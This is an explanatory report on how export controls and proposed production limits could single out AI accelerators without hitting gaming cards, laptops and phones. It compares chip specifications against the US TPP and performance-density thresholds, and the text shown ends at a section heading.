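# Whether AI chips can be controlled without affecting consumer hardware

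## What it means to control AI chips, and why consumer devices are involved

AI chips are processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful ones to China. Some proposals go further and would limit or stop production of such chips worldwide. Phones, laptops and gaming PCs contain closely related chips, many of them made in the same factories, so any control needs a rule for distinguishing the two kinds. How well a rule can do this depends partly on engineering and partly on the purpose of the control.

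Owners of ordinary devices have a stake in the answer, as events in November 2026 showed. A new US rule took effect that month, and the chipmakers TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, the notices also went to consumer-electronics companies. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. An industry insider expected Washington to approve licences for phone chips, but only after delays that could hold up manufacturing. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, counted television and car chips among the products at risk. Yet the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets Chinese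 access to AI computing. (The bureau is the office of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules.)

A strict rule on AI chips could make the fastest graphics cards for gaming PCs slower or harder to buy. If the rule is loose, AI companies might buy the same cards, which would push up the price.

### Processors, GPUs and AI accelerators

A processor is a chip that runs programs by fetching numbers from memory, doing arithmetic on them and storing the results. A laptop's central processor has a small number of powerful cores, the units that do the calculating, and each can switch quickly between very different tasks. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler cores that perform the same kind of operation at the same time. Engineers developed it for games, where each of several million pixels needs its own small calculation many times a second.

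Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, turned out to need much the same thing. A network consists largely of big tables of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using data, and inference means running the finished network. Both are mainly multiplication and addition, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so thousands of cores can share the work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training.

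An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to train or run AI models in data centres. Examples include Nvidia's H200, which descends from graphics chips, and Google's TPU, which does not. Consumer GPUs, such as those on Nvidia's GeForce RTX cards, are graphics processors for gaming and personal computers.

Data-centre AI chips and gaming graphics cards are closely related. The *Business* section of NVIDIA's annual report for fiscal 2026 describes a single "unified underlying programmable architecture" for all the company's markets, with different software on top. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation includes both data-centre racks and the RTX 50 series for gamers. All RTX-class GPUs have tensor cores, circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, which games use to raise frame rates and sharpen the picture. A rule that restricted every chip with AI circuitry would therefore also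 restrict ordinary gaming cards.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's engineers lay out an accelerator's circuits with specialised design software and send the resulting files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. The largest foundry is TSMC. Machines at the foundry project the circuit pattern onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, one layer at a time. Between exposures, other machines deposit and etch material.

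The industry sorts chipmaking technology into generations called process nodes, which are named in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer node and, generally, more transistors (the tiny switches that make up a circuit) in the same area. Most leading AI chips are made on nodes of 7 nanometres or smaller, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The processors in recent high-end phones are also made on nodes in this range.

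The factory makes many copies of the chip on each wafer, and a saw cuts the wafer into separate dies. Most AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Almost no consumer products have it. Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory stacks into one closely connected unit. The foundry may do this itself or leave it to a contractor known as an OSAT, short for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test".

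Many of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers, system integrators and distributors, who build the chips into larger machines and sell them on. The machines end up in data centres, often owned by cloud providers. Fast links connect them, and Nvidia says hundreds of thousands of GPUs can work together as one computer. The AI company whose model runs on the chips may be based in another country and rent the hardware without ever having owned any of it.

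A gaming card starts out the same way, with Nvidia designing the GPU and a foundry making it. A board manufacturer then mounts the GPU on a card with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, and the card goes to a shop or a PC maker.

### Where a control can act

Governments can intervene at each step. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware is better suited to regulation than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and a few companies dominate several key steps in making them.

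Chipmaking tools are the furthest upstream. Their suppliers include ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan and Applied Materials of the United States, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the US controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It describes how Washington first blocked finished AI chips, then the software and machinery for designing and making chips, and then the components that China would need to build such machinery itself. A lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern, can print a phone processor as well as an accelerator, so withholding the machine affects whatever the factory would have made with it.

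A foundry can refuse an order at the fabrication stage. It has the design files and can estimate a die's transistor count, but it relies largely on the customer to say what product the die will go into. A packaging company can also see whether HBM is placed beside the die, which gives it one more clue about the product.

An AI accelerator needs both a processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a government can limit accelerators by restricting either one. The United States left memory mostly unrestricted for two years. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted processors but set no country-wide limit on AI memory, so Chinese firms kept buying HBM in very large volumes. Which part is restricted matters a good deal to consumers, because their devices need processors from advanced nodes but rarely need HBM.

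Officials traditionally check chips at export, by which point each chip has a name, a specification and a buyer that they can take into account. Control can also continue after the sale, through the chip's ownership. An international registry of AI chips, one of the mechanisms Sastry and colleagues discuss, would record who holds each one.

The last point at which AI chips can be controlled is when they are used. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared free to rent time on them in other countries, and how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips. Export checks could do little to restrict this trade because the hardware never entered China. The November 2026 rule extends controls to large-scale use of this kind.

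Controls applied later in this chain are harder to enforce but easier to target. A handful of firms make the most advanced tools, and not many more run leading-edge foundries, so officials have few companies to monitor upstream. Downstream, there are countless resellers and owners. But a chip's purpose becomes clear only late in its life. Nobody can tell from a lithography machine whether its output will play games or train a chatbot, while a data centre operator usually has a fair idea of what its customers are doing. Early controls are therefore more likely than late ones to catch consumer goods, but less likely to miss their intended targets.

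### Spillover and leakage

A control that tries to separate AI chips from consumer chips can fail in two ways. Spillover occurs when the control affects consumer products it was not aimed at. For example, a graphics card may no longer be sold, or a phone may be released late because its maker is waiting for a licence. Leakage occurs when AI work moves to hardware the control does not cover. The standard example is a company that cannot buy accelerators and fills its racks with gaming cards instead.

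| | The control covers the hardware | The control leaves the hardware free |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware in ordinary consumer use** | Spillover | Intended result |
| **Hardware doing the AI work that the control targets** | Intended result | Leakage |

Suppose a government restricts all chips above a certain speed. If it sets the limit just above the fastest gaming card, gamers lose nothing, but an AI company can buy those cards in bulk. If it sets the limit below that card's speed, both the company and gamers lose access to it. Lowering the limit therefore reduces leakage to AI companies but increases spillover onto consumers. A rule about speed cannot separate gaming from AI use, because the card is equally fast in a gaming PC and in a rack of eight.

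This trade-off applies to a given dividing line, and a different line may do better on both counts. If accelerators and consumer chips differ only a little in speed but a great deal in memory, a rule based on memory will misclassify fewer chips of both kinds than a rule based on speed. A government can also combine several measures or consider who the buyer is. How much any of this helps depends on the hardware, which changes, so a line that separates the two kinds of chip cleanly one year may not do so a few years later. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing out of regulation, and they describe the US controls as deliberately sparing gaming chips. They also warn that consumer chips are becoming powerful enough for the uses the controls were meant to block.

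Smuggling is a different problem from leakage. The rule already covers smuggled accelerators, so a better definition of an AI chip would not have stopped them. Nor would it have stopped people from renting accelerators abroad, because the definition was adequate but the control was applied at the wrong point. Smuggling and overseas rental can both ruin a policy, but they have little bearing on whether AI hardware can be distinguished from consumer hardware.

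Spillover can affect products that officials don't want to restrict and would license if asked, as happened with phone chips in November 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, packaging and testing companies could previously verify that a chip fell outside the restrictions, but the new rule ended this option for the affected Chinese customers. Phone chips then had to wait for individual licences. The harm came from the delay in proving that the chips were harmless, which would not show up in a count of banned products.

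### What the control is for

How much leakage and spillover a government can accept depends on its aim. The US controls are meant to deny China advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes their stated intent as to restrict China's access to advanced chip technology and its ability to produce advanced chips, and to curtail its access to related computing and AI. Such a policy can tolerate moderate leakage because it still achieves something if Chinese developers fall back on gaming cards and do the same work more slowly and at greater expense. Its spillover mainly affects buyers in the target country and the companies that supply them, and consumers elsewhere may never notice it.

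A government might instead want only to know who is training very large models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, had this purpose. According to Sastry and colleagues, it required US companies to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and computing clusters that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second within a single data centre. A company that comes under such a rule by mistake has to file a report, but it can still sell its products. A single PC falls far below the thresholds. Switching to gaming cards would not help anyone avoid detection either, provided the cards were in one place, because the thresholds are set in operations, whatever chip performs them. Missing a large run is a more serious failure for a monitoring scheme, because a run that someone has deliberately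 concealed may be the one regulators most need to know about.

Capping or stopping production is much more demanding. Sastry and colleagues include changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of compute policy, though they differ widely over which of the uses they list would be desirable. A worldwide halt would bind every AI developer, including the richest, and give them all a reason to look for substitutes among the chips factories could still make. Leakage that would only weaken an export control could defeat a halt. The spillover would also be wider, because no home market would be exempt. If the definition of an AI chip included the fastest gaming card, nobody anywhere could buy a new one. A halt therefore leaves the least room for leakage or spillover and gives people the strongest incentive to exploit any gap. A cap that only slowed the growth of AI computing could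 tolerate more of both. Neither a cap nor a halt would by itself remove the accelerators already running in data centres.

Almost all practical experience comes from denial, through US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first rule on 7 October 2022 and revised it on 17 October 2023. A third set of rules, published on 5 December 2024, extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Two more rules followed in mid-January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the bureau never enforced, and a rule on the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make. On 15 January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the review of licence applications for certain chips bound for China. The rule that held up the phone chips went on public display on 16 November 2026 and took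 effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

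## How AI accelerators differ from gaming cards, laptop chips and phone chips

AI accelerators and consumer chips do the same kind of arithmetic, but an accelerator does more of it at once, holds more data in its own memory and exchanges results with other chips much faster. Some of these differences reflect what the products are for. Others exist because the maker chose, for commercial reasons, to slow down a feature of the consumer chip or leave it out. Controls that rely on these commercial differences are less secure, because the maker can remove them in its next product.

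### The shared arithmetic

A game stores each object as a mesh of points in space. To draw the object from the player's viewpoint, the GPU multiplies each point's coordinates by a four-by-four table of numbers, called a matrix, that encodes rotation and perspective. This takes 16 multiplications per point. A neural network layer performs the same operation on a larger scale, multiplying a list of inputs by a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs almost 17 million multiplications for each word or word fragment that passes through it.

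At first, GPUs did both jobs on general-purpose cores. In 2017 Nvidia began adding specialised matrix circuits called tensor cores. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third to the result. It could do 64 multiplications, each with an addition, in one tick of the chip's clock. Later versions handle larger matrices.

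Games now use these circuits for more than raising frame rates. NVIDIA's technical paper on the RTX 50 series describes small neural networks that render faces, skin and surface materials, and a scheduler that lets several AI models run alongside the graphics, such as models for speech or animation.

Nvidia's Blackwell gaming and data-centre chips share an architecture but use different dies. Each data-centre GPU has two large compute dies, while the gaming cards use a separate range of dies, as Lynskey explains in *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*.

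### The products side by side

The table below compares three accelerators with a workstation card, a gaming card and a laptop GPU. Rubin is Nvidia's current data-centre GPU. The TPU7x, also called Ironwood, is Google's seventh-generation AI chip. The RTX PRO 6000 is a card for engineers, designers and other professionals.

The speed column is for operations on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. It lists "dense" speeds, meaning the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that at least two of every four numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. For the H200, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations per second, while Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* also gives the dense figure, 990 trillion.

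| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Connection to other chips (GB per second) | Transistors (billions) | Die area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 288 GB HBM4 | 19.2–22 | 3,000–3,600 | 336 | two dies, each near the maximum printable size |
| Google TPU7x | 2,307 | 192 GB HBM | 7.4 | 1,200 | not published | not published |
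| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 141 GB HBM3e | 4.8 | 900 | 80 | about 814 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 504 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 1.8 | 128 (standard slot) | 92.2 | 750 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 210 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1.8 | 128 (standard slot) | 92.2 | 750 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 for laptops | 89–114 | 24 GB GDDR7 | about 0.9 | no dedicated link | 45.6 | 378 |

Most of these figures come from the chipmakers. Rubin's figures for bandwidth and links are ranges because NVIDIA's product page lists lower values than the company's technical blog. The TPU's figures are from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The H200 uses the same processor die as the older H100, so its transistor count comes from the H100 figure in Silicon Wire's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* and its die area from WhatPSU's H100 figure. The laptop speeds are double the general-purpose rates in HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*, assuming the same ratio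 as on NVIDIA's desktop gaming cards.

Each product in the table is roughly twice as fast as the one below it, so there is no wide gap in which to set a speed limit. Memory and connection speed separate the accelerators from the other chips more clearly. All three accelerators use HBM, which none of the other chips has, and connection speed drops sevenfold between the last accelerator and the next chip down.

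The choice of speed measure also matters. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which runs on the general-purpose cores, the RTX 5090 reaches 104.8 trillion operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for the H200 and 130 trillion for Rubin. A rule based on this measure would rank the gaming card above the H200. Counting tensor cores would not distinguish Rubin from the RTX 5090 well either, because Rubin has 896 and the RTX 5090 has 680. Rubin's lead comes from the speed of each tensor core, which for 16-bit work is more than 14 times that of a tensor core in the RTX 5090.

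Number formats do not separate AI accelerators from gaming cards either. Formats with fewer bits take less memory and allow faster arithmetic but are less precise, and AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, 8 and in some cases 4. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, also supports the 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The H200 is about 20 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, because Nvidia gives the RTX 5090 only enough 64-bit circuitry for programs to run correctly. But AI hardly uses 64-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit arithmetic has become a lower priority in data-centre GPUs too, and Rubin is no faster at it than the H200.

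### Memory size and bandwidth

A chip can run a model quickly only if its memory can hold the model's weights. A model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 GB at 16 bits per weight, so it barely fits on an RTX 5090. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, which just fits on an H200 but would need at least five RTX 5090s. Training a model takes several times more memory than running it, because the chips must also store intermediate results and a record of earlier adjustments to the weights.

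Bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, limits how fast a chatbot can answer. The model produces its reply one word fragment at a time, and in the simplest kind of model, the chip has to read every weight for each fragment. If the weights take up 28 GB, an RTX 5090, with a bandwidth of 1.8 TB per second, can produce at most 64 fragments per second for a single user. The limit is about 170 for an H200 and nearly 700 for Rubin.

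The arithmetic takes far less time. Each fragment needs about 28 billion operations, so the RTX 5090's tensor cores could in principle handle some 7,500 fragments per second. They are idle more than 99% of the time because the memory can't supply data fast enough. NVIDIA says the memory system also limits this phase of AI work on its data-centre chips. Operators get round the problem partly by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights is used for all of them. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, and a card with 32 GB soon runs out.

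Graphics cards use a type of memory called GDDR, which sits in separate chips on the circuit board and sends data very fast along relatively few wires. The RTX 5090 has 512 of these wires, each carrying 28 billion bits per second. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has many more wires, too fine and close together for an ordinary circuit board, so the maker has to put the memory and processor in the same package. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe GDDR as slower but cheaper than HBM. Nvidia switched to HBM for data-centre GPUs from 2016 and kept GDDR for desktops and workstations.

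Phones and many laptops, including Apple's, have no separate graphics memory. The central processor, the graphics cores and a small matrix unit sit on one die and share a pool of low-power memory, which saves space and battery power. This can give a laptop's graphics cores more memory than a gaming card has, although that memory is slower than the RTX 5090's. Power also limits phone and laptop chips. A phone chip runs on a few watts, while the RTX 5090 draws up to 575. Even the laptop GPU that Nvidia sells under the same name is limited to between 95 and 150 watts, and it uses the smaller die from the desktop RTX 5080.

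### Links between chips, and packaging

No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among thousands. In the simplest arrangement, each chip processes different data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips have to combine these changes before the next step can begin.

For the model with 14 billion weights, one set of changes comes to 28 GB. A graphics card sends it through a PCIe slot, the standard socket inside a PC, which carries 64 GB per second in each direction, so the transfer takes about 0.44 seconds. NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, would take about 0.06 seconds on an H200 and 0.02 on Rubin. Real systems divide up the transfers and overlap them with calculation, but a slow connection still leaves expensive processors idle.

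Makers now design accelerators around these links. The 72 Rubin GPUs in Nvidia's flagship rack behave as a single accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Google connects each TPU7x directly to its neighbours in three dimensions, in groups of up to 9,216 chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a network that can join more than 134,000 of Google's next training chips, the TPU 8t.

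A gaming PC normally has one graphics card, so it has no second card for a fast link to connect to. Phones have even less use for such a link. A rule against very fast links would therefore barely affect consumers, but it would not stop a buyer from putting gaming cards into ordinary servers and accepting the slower connection.

Advanced packaging also lets accelerators use more silicon than fits on one die. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at a time, which caps the size of a single die. Nvidia builds Rubin by joining two dies of about the maximum size, so that software can treat them as one GPU. Google also builds the TPU7x from two pieces, but its software presents them to programmers as two devices.

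The RTX 5090 has a single, very large die of 750 square millimetres. It is slightly smaller than the H200's die but contains more transistors, 92 billion compared with 80 billion. A foundry that counted transistors per die would therefore rank the gaming card above the H200.

### Error correction, cooling and shape

Bits in memory occasionally flip by accident. In a game this might discolour a pixel for one frame, but in a training run that lasts for weeks it can corrupt the result without anyone noticing. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the chip detect and repair such mistakes. Having this feature doesn't reliably show that a card is meant for AI, because professionals in other fields also pay for reliability. For example, the retailer Source Code lists error correction on the RTX 6000 Ada, a previous-generation workstation card.

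Cooling and shape also differ. A gaming card has its own fans and blows hot air around a PC case, which makes it awkward to pack tightly into a server. Many data-centre cards have no fans and rely on the server's fans instead. Denser systems use liquid cooling, as Nvidia does for its Rubin racks and Google does for its TPU7x chips, which XPU.pub estimates draw about 1 kilowatt each.

AI accelerators and gaming cards overlap a good deal, though. Nvidia sells a version of the H200 as an air-cooled card that fits a standard PCIe slot and draws up to 600 watts, slightly more than the RTX 5090. Buyers can also modify gaming cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites news reports of Chinese workshops that give gaming cards more memory or a shape better suited to servers.

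### Limits the maker chooses

HBM, advanced packaging and liquid cooling add cost and do little for games, so a maker would leave them out of consumer products even if no data-centre business existed. Other restrictions are harder to explain this way. The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 provide the clearest evidence because Nvidia builds both around the same die.

When a tensor core multiplies matrices, it adds up a long series of products. It can keep the running total in 16 bits or in 32, and 32 bits prevent small rounding errors from building up. NVIDIA associates the 32-bit total with training. Using 32 bits doesn't slow the workstation card, but it halves the gaming card's speed, from 419 trillion operations per second to 209.5 trillion. With 16-bit totals, the two cards do the same amount of work per active core and clock tick, so the gaming card's hardware could evidently run faster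 with 32-bit totals than it does. The RTX 3090 and 4090 have the same restriction, but the workstation cards built on their dies do not. Without the restriction, Rubin would be between nine and ten times as fast as the RTX 5090 at this work, instead of 19 times.

The RTX PRO 6000 also has 96 GB of memory, three times as much as the gaming card, of the same type and with the same bandwidth. Cost explains some of the difference, since memory is expensive and few games could fill 96 GB, but the die supports the larger amount.

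The full die has 192 groups of cores, of which the workstation card uses 188 and the gaming card 170. The maker disables groups partly because manufacturing defects spoil some of them on many dies. It throws fewer dies away if it can sell the defective ones in a cheaper product.

The RTX 3090 had a connector for NVLink, but its successors have none. Engineering alone could explain the decision, because the connector takes up space on the die and is of little use to someone with a single card. Leaving it out also makes gaming cards less attractive to data centres, so it is hard to classify the omission as an engineering choice or a commercial one.

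Some restrictions are purely contractual. IAPS points out that Nvidia's licence for its consumer driver, the software that lets a computer operate a gaming card, prohibits use in data centres. A company that ignores the licence may lose its warranty and technical support, but the card works just as well.

Nvidia has a strong incentive to maintain such restrictions, because it would lose sales of data-centre GPUs, its most expensive products, if businesses could easily use consumer GPUs instead. IAPS estimated in 2024 that high-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS warns that Nvidia might make consumer cards better at AI if they became its only means of selling to China's AI market. A government that relied on these restrictions would need to write them into the rule, because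 nothing else obliges Nvidia to keep them.

### Whether the gap is widening

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that dense 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. Memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double, and release prices took about five. Nvidia's claims of faster progress, known as Huang's law after its chief executive, compare speeds across different number formats, so a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic counts as an improvement in the chip.

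Gaming cards have improved more slowly. Between the RTX 3090 of 2020 and the RTX 5090 of 2025, 16-bit speed rose from 71.2 trillion to 209.5 trillion operations per second. It doubled about every 2.8 years, though this estimate rests on only three cards. Most of the increase came with the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* reports that the RTX 4090 was 132% faster than the RTX 3090 in ordinary arithmetic, while the RTX 5090 was only 27% faster than the RTX 4090. It also reports that Nvidia made the two newer cards on the same process. Memory stayed at 24 GB with the RTX 4090 and rose to 32 GB with the RTX 5090.

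Nvidia's AI accelerators have roughly tripled their speed advantage over its gaming cards. At dense 16-bit work, the H200, whose processor dates from 2022, is six times as fast as the RTX 4090 from the same year, and Rubin is 19 times as fast as the RTX 5090. Nvidia halves the speed of both gaming cards, so the halving cannot explain the increase. Rubin's second die accounts for about a factor of two, and improvements to each die account for the remaining factor of 1.6.

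IAPS expected the gap to grow more slowly. In 2024, it estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the figure of 19 because training speed in practice also depends on memory and links, not just peak arithmetic speed. Even so, the gap in peak speed has grown much faster than the gap IAPS forecast.

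The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. At that price, it offers more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar than a Rubin GPU if the Rubin costs more than about $38,000. A buyer who cares mainly about total arithmetic may still find gaming cards better value, even as each card falls further behind AI accelerators.

A widening gap between AI accelerators and gaming cards makes it easier to set a limit that falls between them. But gaming cards are still getting faster, so the limit would have to rise over time to avoid covering new models. As more games use neural networks, makers could also put more matrix circuits into consumer cards, which would narrow the gap again.

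### Products that fall between the two

Workstation cards are the hardest to classify. The RTX PRO 6000 has about half the H200's 16-bit speed and two-thirds as much memory, but it uses ordinary graphics memory and lacks NVLink. An architect might use it to render buildings, and an AI developer might use it to run models too large for a gaming card. Nvidia also offers a 300-watt version that keeps 87% of the speed. It uses half the power, so it is easier to install several in one machine.

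Some cards that Nvidia sells for data centres resemble graphics hardware. The L40S, which Source Code lists as a computing accelerator, has no fans of its own and is plainly meant for servers. But its 48 GB of memory is GDDR, as on the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card of the same generation. A rule that used HBM to identify accelerators would cover neither card.

Another exception is the Groq 3 LPU, which Nvidia sells for running models quickly. According to Hashrate Index, it relies on about 500 MB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of around 80 TB per second. A model with 28 GB of weights would need at least 56 of these chips. A rack of them is clearly not consumer hardware, but a definition that required HBM would exclude them.

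Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine for AI developers, is small enough to sit beside a monitor. Its processor and graphics cores share a large amount of low-power memory, much as in an Apple laptop. It can hold models too big for an RTX 5090, but it reads data from memory more slowly. Its hardware resembles that of a powerful laptop, but Nvidia markets it for AI work, so a rule based on specifications could classify it differently from one based on marketing.

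## Performance thresholds and the consumer cards that cross them

The US export-control list identifies AI chips by their total arithmetic speed and their speed per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card exceeds both limits for the most restricted class. The H20, an accelerator that Nvidia built for Chinese data centres, falls below both, so the United States restricted it separately in April 2025.

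### How the export rules score a chip

Entry 3A090 of the list covers advanced AI chips. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Data sheets list this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Multiplying the listed speed by the bit length therefore gives the formula's result.

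Chips typically work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and TPP cancels this out by multiplying speed by bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800 in both formats. If the results differ between formats, the highest counts. The speeds are theoretical peaks for dense matrices, and the exporter adds together those of all the processing units on the chip.

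The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries use at the 16-nanometre node and below.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
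| 3A090.b | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Neither class covers chips with a TPP below 1,600, or chips below 4,800 that their makers do not design or market for data centres. Consumer chips above 4,800 can qualify for a licence exception.

The bureau introduced these numbers in October 2023 and kept them in its 2025 text. The November 2026 rule changed which destinations need a licence and how foundries show that a chip is exempt. Neither Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) nor National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists any change to the thresholds.

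### The sums for five chips

The **Nvidia H100** accelerator performs 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 19.5. Both figures are more than three times the limits for 3A090.a. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* supports the TPP figure by citing an analyst who equated a cap of 790 million TPP with nearly 50,000 H100s, or about 15,800 each.

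The Nvidia H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, or 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This estimate uses the H100's TPP, which the H200 shares, and Del Sozzo and colleagues' finding that Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU of 2025 had 3.54 times the TPP of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the H20. The H20's density is 2.9 because it uses the H100's die with much of the arithmetic capacity disabled. It falls outside the first line of 3A090.b because its TPP is just below 2,400, and outside the second because its density is below 3.2.

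Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the RTX 5090, a gaming card. The dense speed is half that, 1,676 trillion, which multiplied by 4 bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,704. The 16-bit speed of 419 trillion gives the same TPP. Dividing the TPP by the chip's area of 750 square millimetres gives a performance density of 8.9, so the card meets both tests for 3A090.a.

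Nvidia halves the RTX 5090's 16-bit speed when the card keeps its running totals in 32 bits, as training usually requires. At that speed the TPP would be 3,352, low enough to exempt the card as a consumer product. But the TPP formula accounts for the length of the numbers being multiplied, not of the running totals, so this restriction doesn't lower the card's official TPP.

Apple doesn't publish a TPP for its laptop chips, but a rough estimate for the M4 Max is just under 900. Apple lists 38 trillion operations per second for the M4 generation's matrix unit, which contributes 304 if these are 8-bit operations. The M4 Max's graphics cores perform roughly 18 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which adds about 580.

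The matrix unit in Apple's A17 Pro, a 2023 phone chip, performs 35 trillion operations per second. If these are 8-bit operations, the unit contributes 280 to the chip's total processing performance (TPP), and the graphics cores add about 70. The die is roughly 104 square millimetres, so a TPP of about 350 gives a performance density of 3.4, which is higher than the H20's.

Both Apple chips are well below the 1,600 minimum, so the phone chips that the November 2026 rule delayed were probably far below the thresholds too, and the difficulty was proving it. But the gaming-laptop version of the RTX 5090 has a TPP of 2,850 to 3,650, depending on its power limit, and a density of at least 7.5. It would fall into 3A090.a without the exemption for products not aimed at data centres.

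### Why the gaming card outranks the H20

The RTX 5090 has 2.8 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. It runs at half speed when adding up results in 32-bit precision, but still does 1.4 times as much arithmetic per second as the H20. The H20 is nonetheless better for running large models because it has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies about 4,000 GB per second, compared with 32 GB and 1,792 GB per second for the RTX 5090. The H20's memory is also faster than that of the H100, which supplies 3,350 GB per second.

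With the 28 GB model from the previous section, memory bandwidth limits the RTX 5090 to 64 word fragments per second for a single user. The H100 can generate about 120 and the H20 about 143. The H20 is faster than the H100 despite having only 15% of its TPP, because neither chip comes close to using all its arithmetic capacity.

Serving many users at once makes arithmetic speed matter more relative to memory bandwidth, because each reading of the weights serves all of them. The H20's arithmetic speed limits it to about 5,300 fragments per second in total. In principle, an RTX 5090 could exceed that with 83 simultaneous users, but the weights leave only 4 GB of its memory free, or 48 MB per user. A model of this size typically needs about 0.2 MB for each fragment of a conversation, so each user would have room for about 240 fragments, or a paragraph or two. The H20 would have room for about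 4,000 per user.

Training depends more on arithmetic, and the H20 is much weaker than the H100 at that. It still has an advantage over the RTX 5090 when many chips work together, because each H20 can exchange 900 GB per second with other chips, compared with 128 GB per second through the RTX 5090's slot. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise the thresholds for leaving out memory size and bandwidth, which matter particularly for AI.

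In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia reported that the requirement also applied to any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government did not change the thresholds in 3A090.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

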